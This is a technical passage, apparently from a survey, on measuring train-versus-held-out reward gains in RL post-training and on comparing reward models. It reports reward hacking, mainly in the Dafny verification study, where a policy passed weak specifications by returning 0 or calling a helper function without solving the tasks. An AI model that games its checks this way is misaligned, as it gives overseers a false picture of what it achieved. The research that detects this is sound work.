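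Small gaps take many prompts to detect. With the same illustrative values, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 requires about 2,200 prompts in each set, whereas detecting a gain of 0.1 took 273.

The correction factor for a fixed list of training prompts is appropriate for a claim about the gain on that list, but not for the gap between the training and held-out gains, which is meant to isolate the effect of having trained on a prompt. A training set may by chance contain many prompts that are easy to improve on, and this would affect the gap even if every training prompt were scored.

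Much of the run noise cancels when the two gains are subtracted, because a run that goes well usually raises the reward on both sets. The evaluator should therefore compute the gap within each run and then take the standard error of those gaps. In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the proxy RM-Gemma-2B gave gains of 0.330 ± 0.176 on training prompts and 0.338 ± 0.178 on test prompts over three runs. Treating the two figures as independent would give their difference a standard error of 0.14. The true run noise in the gap is probably far smaller, but readers cannot calculate it without the results of each run.

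### The gaps in the Princeton experiments

The same study provides the most extensive published comparison, reporting both gains for 13 reward models in each of six settings. With the best reward model for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gain was 0.374 on training prompts and 0.369 on test prompts. Large losses also carried over to test prompts. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the InternLM2-1.8B reward model produced gains of −1.945 on training prompts and −1.960 on test prompts.

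The table summarises the gaps calculated from these results. ArmoRM is the gold reward model except in the last row, and the prompts come from UltraFeedback except in the fifth row, which uses WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests.

| Setting | Average gap | Range over 13 reward models | Reward models with the larger gain on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.004 | −0.020 to 0.005 | 11 |
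| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.022 to 0.015 | 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.004 | −0.015 to 0.007 | 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.024 | 0.019 to 0.033 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, WildChat | 0.024 | 0.004 to 0.033 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Skywork 8B as gold | 0.018 | −0.008 to 0.056 | 1 |

The first row looks odd, since training should not help more on prompts it never used. For 11 of the 13 reward models, the test gain was slightly larger, with one tie. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the 13 comparisons were independent, but they are far from independent. All 13 policies answered the same 500 training prompts and the same 500 test prompts, so a test set with slightly more room for improvement would push every comparison toward a larger test gain. The policies also started from the same initial policy. If the experimenters scored its outputs once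 and reused the scores, any error in the two "before" averages shifts all 13 gaps together.

The shared error can be estimated only roughly, because the tables contain only averages over prompts. The earlier examples for Pythia-2.8B used a variance of 0.256 within a prompt and assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 in the gain across prompts. With those values, the gap between two sets of 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.024. All six averages in the table are within roughly one standard error of zero, including the OLMo result, where all 13 reward models favoured the training prompts. The OLMo policies may have learned something specific to those prompts, or the gap may come from which prompts happened to be drawn. Settling this would require more prompts rather than more reward models.

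It is clearer that most of the training gain carries over to test prompts than whether the gap is positive or negative. For OLMo, which had the largest gap relative to its gain, about 90% of the average training gain also appeared on test prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, even a gap of 0.05, about two standard errors, would leave most of the 0.374 gain.

Brief training is the most likely reason the gaps are so small. Two passes with four outputs per prompt gave only eight scored outputs for each prompt, and the learning rate was low. Razin and colleagues trained for three passes with two outputs per prompt, which gave six. Neither model had much opportunity to learn a particular answer to a particular request. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the number of passes, but other researchers have trained for much longer on the same prompts.

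### What happens when training repeats its prompts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested repetition directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, and scored them on 500 held-out problems from the same source. Every run in the repetition experiment used the same total number of training problems, counting repeats, so one run might go through a large set once and another 25 times through a set one twenty-fifth the size. The smaller sets kept the same mix of difficulty, and every run went from easy problems to hard ones.

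Final held-out accuracy barely changed with up to 25 repetitions but was clearly worse at 100, which Tan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Because more repetition always came with fewer different problems, the design cannot separate the two effects. This matters little to a developer with a small collection, who faces both together. The experiment compares only held-out scores, so it shows when repetition starts to lower accuracy on new problems but doesn't measure the gap between training and held-out gains.

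*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) recorded both training and held-out scores with far fewer prompts. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks and validated it on 265. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier that checks whether a program satisfies its formal specification. A program scored 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 500 updates, or about 13 passes through the training set, with eight outputs per task on each pass, so each task contributed roughly 105 scored outputs.

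| Point in training | Passes | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | Not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430 (best validation) | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The thesis calls the difference between the last two columns the gap, and it grew from 0.013 to 0.212. Both values are differences between final scores, because there is no training score from before the run. If the initial policy did as badly on the training tasks as on the held-out tasks, the gap in gains would be about the same.

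Tan interprets the divergence as overfitting. That is plausible after 13 passes through 618 tasks, and the training curve was above the validation curve on average, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The validation reward fell by 0.042, and its standard error is about 0.03 with 265 tasks and one output per task. The peak was also the best of about 100 validation scores, so some of the later fall is regression to the mean. The training figures are noisier still, and their standard error could be around 0.1 if each comes from a single batch of 16 tasks.

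A more important problem affected both the training and held-out gains. On five validation tasks logged throughout training, the policy often earned the reward without solving the intended problem. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy learned to call it. Both sets contained weak specifications like these, so exploiting them raised the reward on both. The gap between the two gains was therefore almost zero until late in training, even though much of the gain did not come from solving the intended problems. Held-out prompts protect against memorisation, but they cannot expose a flaw in the ground truth that both sets share.

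### Training on a single example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step. For comparison, they trained the same model on a set of 1,209 problems that included the problems used in the single-problem runs.

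| Training set | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Two problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% before step 100, but the benchmark scores kept rising. Training on one problem raised the six-benchmark average by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on a different problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. With the larger training set, the benchmark scores stopped improving after about step 1,000, although training accuracy was still below its ceiling after 2,000 steps.

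The policy eventually overfit. After roughly 1,400 steps and 1.4 million answers on the first problem, its reasoning on that problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. But its answers to benchmark problems stayed readable and accurate.

This case shows why the gap is a poor summary on its own. The first problem asks for a wind speed, and its stored answer is 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. The initial policy gave 12.8 only 6.3% of the time, so the gain on that training prompt was more than 90 points. The largest MATH500 gain in the table is 38.8 points, which makes the gap over 50 points. The held-out gain was as good as that from 1,209 problems, even though a gap this large would normally suggest severe memorisation. After step 100 the gap shrank, because only the benchmark scores could still rise.

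Training on one problem about wind pressure raised accuracy in every subject area of MATH500. That problem cannot have taught the model geometry or number theory, so most of the improvement must have come from general changes in how the model answers. Wang and colleagues found that part of it came from fixing the answer format, as it did when training on the full set. Rewarding only varied outputs, not correct answers, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points. Contamination may have contributed too, since a larger model in the same series could complete many MATH500 problems from memory.

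The result also fits the harm that Tan and colleagues found at 100 repetitions. They compared small sets with larger ones after the same amount of training, so "overfitting" meant doing worse than with a larger set, not falling back to the initial policy's score. In the one-example study, the initial policy scored so low that general changes alone could produce a large gain.

Gains from training on unrelated prompts are further evidence that training changes the policy in general ways. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes, with one output per prompt in each pass. Training on mathematics problems with an answer checker raised MATH500 accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on open-ended chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 79.2%, although the policy never received a mathematical answer to compare with its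 own. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the two policies gained 24.4 and 23.8 points. If most of a gain comes from changes that help on almost any prompt, the training and held-out gains will be similar.

Gains do not always transfer this way. Tan and colleagues also trained on mathematics, but found only marginal gains on HumanEval, and their larger models became worse at logic puzzles. The experiments used different models and prompted for code differently, so it is unclear which difference matters. A small gap between training and held-out gains on prompts from one source is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

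### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

Every comparison so far uses held-out prompts. Another approach is to measure the reward on training prompts and use learning theory to prove how much lower it could be on new ones. Until recently, such proofs gave useless bounds for large language models, such as an accuracy of at least −300%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first useful bounds for reinforcement learning on models with billions of parameters.

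They split the error into two parts. Prompt error arises because the training prompts are only a sample of all possible prompts, and the policy was fitted to that sample. Generation error is sampling noise. For $N$ training prompts, $k$ outputs per prompt and a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$V_{\mathcal D}\;\ge\;\hat V_S-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

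$V_{\mathcal D}$ is the policy's expected reward on new prompts, and $\hat V_S$ is its measured reward on the training prompts. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the first bracket, the 1 comes from the prompt error and the $1/\sqrt k$ from the generation error, so sampling more outputs shrinks only the generation error, which was negligible with 64 outputs per prompt.

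$C$ is the number of bits needed to describe the update, which is the difference between the trained and initial weights. The guarantee depends on $C$ because training chooses the update based on the training prompts, and some possible updates will do well on those prompts by luck. The guarantee therefore has to cover every update that training could have chosen, and a description of $C$ bits can distinguish at most $2^C$ updates. With a shorter description, there are fewer updates that could do well by luck, and the update can store less about individual prompts.

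The mathematics experiment had 456,285 training prompts. With $\delta=0.05$ and an illustrative update of 7,000 bits, the penalty is about 8 percentage points. It reaches 100 points, where the guarantee becomes worthless, at about a million bits. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. Storing that update uncompressed at 16 bits per weight takes 64 billion bits, which gives a penalty of roughly 25,000 points. Even standard LoRA, which trains a small adapter, gave a worthless bound for the 4-billion-parameter model, however coarsely Zhu and colleagues rounded the adapter's weights.

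They therefore changed the training method. First they trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and a standard adapter. Then they trained a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate the teacher on the student's own outputs, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

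On the four tasks (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. It was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so a gain of at least that size should hold on new prompts. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, because two of the tasks accepted answers only in a particular wrapper.

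The guarantee covers only the compressed student, so it does not apply if a developer releases the more accurate teacher. It also assumes that training and future prompts are drawn independently from the same source. The database experiment had 2.5 million queries but only 16,583 databases, so the result is more convincing for new questions about similar databases than for questions about unfamiliar kinds of database. A fully fine-tuned model may still generalise well even if this method gives it a worthless bound.

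For most evaluators, a held-out set is simpler and more precise than a compression bound. Zhu and colleagues point out that a bound based on a set of prompts needs no compression term if the policy was chosen without using that set. At 95% confidence, the remaining penalty is 5.5 points for 500 held-out prompts and 1.9 points for 4,096. This works for any model, including a fully fine-tuned one. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why the gap between training and held-out gains can be small, because an update of a few thousand bits is too small to store hundreds of thousands of answers.

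### Patterns and what to check next

| Training gain | Held-out gain | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive and similar | General improvement, or a scoring flaw common to both sets | Score both sets with a second ground truth and read some outputs |
| Positive | Near zero or negative | Memorisation, or held-out prompts from a different source | Compare the "before" scores, then score earlier checkpoints |
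| Near zero | Near zero | Slow optimisation, or a proxy unrelated to the ground truth | See whether the proxy reward rose |
| Negative | Negative | Reward hacking or unstable training | See whether the proxy reward rose |

The Dafny study is a reason to check the scoring before trusting the gains, even when both are positive. Tan later used a language model to rate the specifications, removed weak or leaky ones, and trained again on 919 tasks. The best held-out reward was 0.247, compared with 0.581 in the first run. The two runs used different tasks, so the difference does not measure how much of the original gain was false, but it suggests that weak specifications had made the reward much easier to earn.

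If only the training gain is positive, the developer can score earlier checkpoints to see when the training and held-out curves separated. If the held-out gain rose and then fell, the model probably made too many passes over the training prompts, and the developer can stop sooner or collect more prompts. If the held-out gain never rose, the cause is less clear. The training set may have too little variety, or the held-out prompts may be harder or come from a different source. Comparing the two sets' scores from before training can help detect such a difference between them.

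When both gains are near zero, the problem depends on whether the proxy reward rose. If it stayed flat, the optimiser achieved little. The reward may have varied too little under the initial policy, or training may have been too short. If it rose, the optimiser worked but the proxy rewarded something other than the ground truth. Shang and colleagues produced such a case with two formatting constraints, each worth half the proxy reward. The ground truth was the share of outputs that satisfied both. If one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could learn that one alone, so the proxy reward rose while the ground truth stayed low.

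When both gains are negative, the proxy reward also helps identify the cause. A rising proxy reward indicates reward hacking, while a falling one means the policy was getting worse at its own objective, which suggests unstable training. In the filtered Dafny run, for example, held-out reward fell from 0.247 to 0.097 between steps 120 and 150, a drop of more than four standard errors, and training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090. The training reward was also the proxy, so neither overfitting nor reward hacking explains the decline well. A sensible next experiment would be to lower the learning rate or add a KL penalty, which these runs did not use.

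### Whether new problems became solvable

A higher average on both sets leaves open what kind of improvement took place. The policy may now solve problems that it could never solve before, or it may solve more reliably the problems that it already solved sometimes. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Evaluators use pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over problems. Given $m$ sampled outputs for a problem, of which $c$ are right, the usual unbiased estimate is

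$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two equally common kinds of problem:

| | Chance of solving an easy problem | Chance of solving a hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.90 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

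Accuracy rises by 20 points, and the gain could be the same on training and held-out prompts, even though the policy can no longer solve any of the hard problems. Before training, it solved them about 80% of the time with 32 attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that something similar happens in practice. In their experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their base models when each had only a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when both had many. They concluded that training mostly made the policy more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

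Yin and colleagues found no such reversal up to 32 attempts. They pooled 90 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 and sampled 32 answers to each. Three policies, one trained on mathematics, one on questions from many subjects and one on chat prompts, all had higher pass@$k$ than the base model at every $k$ tested. The base model averaged 7.7% on these competitions and the mathematics policy 14.3%, so most attempts failed, which left plenty of room for pass@$k$ to differ at larger $k$.

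The two findings are compatible, because a reversal could still occur beyond 32 attempts. The evidence at 32 is also noisy, since with 32 samples the estimate of pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one right answer, and with 90 problems its standard error can be as large as 5 points. The result does rule out a strong version of the sharpening account for these policies, in which training makes them more reliable on easy problems but noticeably less likely to solve hard ones within a few dozen attempts.

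To test whether training made new problems solvable, an evaluator can look for held-out problems that the initial policy failed in several hundred attempts and the trained policy solves repeatedly. The evaluator should then confirm the result with fresh samples from both policies, because choosing the problems that changed most also selects results that were partly luck. The solutions should be read too, since a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. If a chatbot gives each user one reply, solving problems more reliably is a real gain, even if it could sometimes solve them before. Pass@$k$ is the better measure for a system that makes many attempts and has a checker to pick out the right one, with $k$ set to the number of attempts the system will make.

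## Using measured gains to compare reward models

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know in advance which one will produce the best policy. Researchers train one policy per reward model, keep everything else the same, and test which property of the reward models predicted the gains. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains four policies on the same questions, each with a different frozen reward model, and grades them with evaluators independent of all four reward models.

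Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks outputs correctly. In the experiments so far, this accuracy has been a poor predictor of gains from policy-gradient training. Better predictors may exist, but most of the experiments compare 6 to 17 reward models, too few to identify better predictors reliably.

### Accuracy, correlation and regret

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. For $m$ pairs, each with an output $y^+$ that the ground truth prefers to $y^-$, it is

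$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\bigl[r_P(x_i,y_i^+)>r_P(x_i,y_i^-)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On-policy accuracy uses pairs sampled from the initial policy. Off-policy accuracy uses pairs from other sources, such as a public benchmark, and is easier to obtain because people can label the pairs once and reuse them for every reward model.

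A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reward variance, which limits how fast policy gradient can raise any reward, depends on how far apart the scores are.

A correlation summarises how closely a property tracks the gain, from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how well a straight line fits them. The Spearman, or rank, correlation uses only their order. For $J$ reward models without ties it is

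$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{J(J^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between reward model $j$'s rank on the property and its rank on the gain.

Regret measures what a developer loses by choosing the reward model that scores highest on the property. If that choice gives a gain of $R_{\text{chosen}}$ and the best available gain is $R_{\text{best}}$, the regret is

$$100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}.$$

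### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues compared six proxy reward models for Pythia-2.8B. They trained five on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. They made the sixth from ArmoRM, their ground truth, by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but leaves little reward variance on those prompts. They measured the gains after half a pass through the prompts. The Pearson correlation with ground-truth gain was 0.834 for reward variance, −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy.

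| Proxy | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 | 6 |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 |

The last column follows from the rank correlations in the paper, because only one order of the six gains can produce them all.

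The sixth proxy has a large effect on the results for accuracy. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the other five proxies in the same order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain. Adding the sixth raises the correlation for variance to 0.71 and lowers the correlation for on-policy accuracy to 0.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise ground-truth reward slowly, which is what the sixth proxy was built to test. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy is unimportant among reward models that developers would actually train. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the reward models considered.

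The correlation for reward variance was lower in other settings. It was 0.409 for Pythia-1B and 0.259, 0.391 and 0.279 in three variations on that experiment. In the first variation, the initial policy had been fine-tuned on the reward models' training data. The five trained proxies then had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, so there was little variation to correlate with the gains.

An average of reward variance and accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.940 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.892 for Pythia-1B, but its correlation was only 0.286 in that first variation. The comparison also tested five predictors on six reward models, and with so few models the best predictor can have a high correlation by chance.

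### How harm-aware accuracy works

Shang and colleagues propose a different repair. Policy gradient makes an output less likely when its proxy score is below the policy's average, so a ranking error between two low-scoring outputs may do no damage. Their harm-aware accuracy forgives such errors. For each pair, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Sample ten outputs from the initial policy on the same prompt, and average their proxy scores to get $\bar V_P(x)$.
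2. Score the two outputs in the pair. If the preferred one scores higher, count the pair as correct.
3. If it does not, compare the other output's score with $\bar V_P(x)$. Count the pair as correct if the score is below this average, and as wrong otherwise.

In one formula,

$$\text{HAcc}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Bigl[r_P(x_i,y_i^-)<\max\bigl\{r_P(x_i,y_i^+),\,\bar V_P(x_i)\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

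Suppose a proxy gives the better of two cover-letter replies a reward of 0.3 and the worse one 0.4. If the policy's average proxy reward is 0.5, training makes both replies less likely, and harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error. If the average is 0.35, training makes the worse reply more likely and the better one less likely, so the error counts. Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than plain accuracy, and it has to be recalculated for each initial policy.

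Some reward model errors even speed up training, because they can keep the policy from concentrating on mediocre replies. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre reply worth 0.8 half the time, an excellent reply worth 1 in 5% of cases, and replies worth −1 otherwise, so that its average reward is 0. In the simplified policy with one adjustable number per output, each number grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its reward above the average. The mediocre reply's number grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the excellent reply's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre reply, which delays its shift to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent reply is rare enough.

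Now suppose a faulty proxy scores the mediocre reply at −1. The average falls to −0.9, the excellent reply's number grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and all the other numbers shrink. Plain accuracy would penalise this proxy for failing to rank the mediocre reply above the bad ones, but harm-aware accuracy would not, because the bad replies also score below the average.

### Thirteen reward models for four policies

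Shang and colleagues tested both measures with 13 public reward models and four initial policies. They computed accuracy on 500 training prompts, using ArmoRM's preferences as the ground truth. They also tried giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to generate, but this did not help consistently. The table gives rank correlations and regrets calculated from their published results. The last column is the average regret from picking one of the 13 reward models at random.

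| Initial policy | Rank correlation, plain | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Regret, plain | Regret, harm-aware | Regret, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 14% |

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the highest plain accuracy, 0.864, and gave a gain of 0.278. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave the best gain, 0.374. Choosing the reward model by plain accuracy therefore has a regret of 100 × (0.374 − 0.278)/0.374, or about 26%, which is about the same as choosing at random.

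GRM-Llama3.2-3B had the highest harm-aware accuracy, 0.930, which gives a regret of zero. The OffsetBias model came second with 0.926, a difference of two pairs on 500 prompts, so a few different verdicts could have raised the regret from 0% to 26%.

Harm-aware accuracy did not help with the other two policies. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave a worse reward model than choosing by plain accuracy, and both did worse than a random choice. For Qwen, the two measures rank the 13 reward models identically because harm-aware accuracy is never more than 0.004 above plain accuracy. The difference is probably this small because the base model's own outputs score so low that few wrongly ranked outputs fall below that model's average score. The random-choice figures for Qwen and the smaller Llama model are high mainly because one reward model ruined both policies.

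Accuracy on a benchmark was a worse guide. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark of the same name, with 1,865 prompts covering skills such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on these prompts, again with ArmoRM's preferences, the most accurate reward model gave regrets of 28%, 24%, 25% and 6% for the four policies, each higher than the regret from plain accuracy on the training prompts.

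### How uncertain the correlations are

An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $J$ reward models comes from Fisher's transformation,

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{J-3}}.$$

The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from $z$, then converts both ends back to correlations.

| Correlation | Reward models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
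| 0.834 | 6 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| 0.409 | 6 | −0.60 to 0.92 |
| −0.507 | 6 | −0.93 to 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 13 | −0.19 to 0.78 |

The results for Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-1B could easily reflect the same underlying correlation, and an observed correlation of 0.4 over 13 reward models is compatible with no true correlation. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability requires about 47 reward models. With three runs for each reward model, that is 141 training runs for a single initial policy.

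Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat the reward models as independent. Six of the 13 public reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the five proxies trained for Pythia-2.8B share an architecture and much of their data.

Two properties measured on the same reward models can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Harm-aware accuracy had the higher rank correlation for three of the four policies and tied for the fourth. This is modest support for harm-aware accuracy, because all four comparisons use the same 13 reward models and 500 pairs.

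**One failed policy can reverse the sign of a Pearson correlation.** The 1-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when trained with InternLM2-1.8B as the reward model, with a gain near −2. Its gains with the other 12 reward models lie between 0.348 and 0.457. Across those 12, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and gain is −0.31, and the rank correlation is −0.71. InternLM2-1.8B also has low accuracy on RewardBench 2, and including it raises the Pearson correlation to 0.50, which looks like fair support for the benchmark, although the rank correlation is still negative at −0.40.

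The figure is positive only because one inaccurate reward model failed badly. A developer would want to know about that failure, but it doesn't help in choosing among the other 12 models, for which higher benchmark accuracy went with smaller gains.

**Noise pulls correlations towards zero.** If $q_g$ is the share of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences between reward models, and $q_a$ is the same share for the property, then

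$$r_{\text{measured}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_g\,q_a}.$$

The 13 gains for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model have a variance of 0.0014. Run noise in a three-run mean contributes only about 0.00003 of this, or 2%, so it cannot explain the weak correlations in that setting.

When Shang and colleagues used a Skywork model as the gold reward model, by contrast, the 12 successful gains had a variance of 0.0033, below the 0.0038 expected from run noise in a three-run mean. Unless runs with the same seed tended to score high or low together, noise alone could account for all the differences between those reward models, and no property of the models could predict them.

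Accuracy measurements are also noisy. An accuracy of 0.82 measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of 0.017, and the 13 plain accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.026, so up to 45% of their variance could come from the choice of pairs. In that worst case, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37. The real share is smaller, because every reward model scored the same pairs and a hard pair lowers many of their accuracies together. Scoring all 9,808 labelled pairs in the training set would have cut the standard error to about 0.004 with no extra training.

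### The best reward model depends on the initial policy

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B gave the smallest gain for three of the four initial policies, and it made two of them much worse. For OLMo it gave the largest gain, 0.281. Its plain accuracy was 0.828 for all four policies because it was measured on the same pairs each time. A property that ignores the policy gives a reward model the same score for every policy, so it cannot predict such differences between policies.

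Razin and colleagues explain how such reversals can happen. Suppose a list of edits and a fully rewritten letter are both good replies to a request for cover-letter advice, but one reward model gives a high score only to lists and another only to rewritten letters. A policy that sometimes writes lists but almost never rewrites the letter will get varied scores from the first reward model and nearly constant scores from the second, so it will learn quickly from the first and very slowly from the second. A policy that sometimes rewrites the letter but almost never writes lists will learn faster from the second.

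Their experiments with four public reward models fit this account. The gains below are averages over three runs, and the fine-tuned policies had only supervised training.

| Initial policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
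| *Off-policy accuracy* | *0.860* | *0.838* | *0.802* | *0.800* |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama model but had the lowest average gain for the instruction-tuned one. Reward variance depends on the policy, but it does not explain all the results in the table. RM-Gemma-2B always had the highest variance but never gave the largest gain, probably because its accuracy was low.

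The training algorithm can also change how reward models rank. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO for the fine-tuned Llama model, the gain from RM-Tulu-V2-8B fell from 0.320 to 0.274, the lowest of the four reward models. The differences between the four were then no larger than the variation between runs, so RM-Tulu-V2-8B had lost its advantage but was not clearly worse than the others.

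### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, on two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, each of 113 reward models chose among them, and the researchers scored the chosen answers. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the scores of the answers it chose. The confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.91, although many of the reward models were variants trained by the same group and so may not be independent.

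They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with PPO. Before training, that model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, which did about as well as a comparable model that scored 60.3 on the tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had been built from a different branch of the model family than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

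The contrast makes sense because the two methods use the scores differently. Best-of-N sampling uses only the top-ranked answer, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it. Policy gradient also depends on the gaps between scores, and it changes the policy until the reward model is scoring outputs unlike those in the benchmark.

Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong training. The Princeton results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest published RewardBench 2 score among the 13 reward models, 30.6, yet it gave the second-largest gain for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Malik and colleagues use test scores as the ground truth, while the Princeton study uses ArmoRM, which may explain the disagreement. The PPO scores come from the best intermediate checkpoint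 across various training settings, so they are somewhat too high.

Other studies have found that more accurate reward models can produce worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judge models that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stored pairs of stories at every size, but when the judges were used to train policies to write stories, the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

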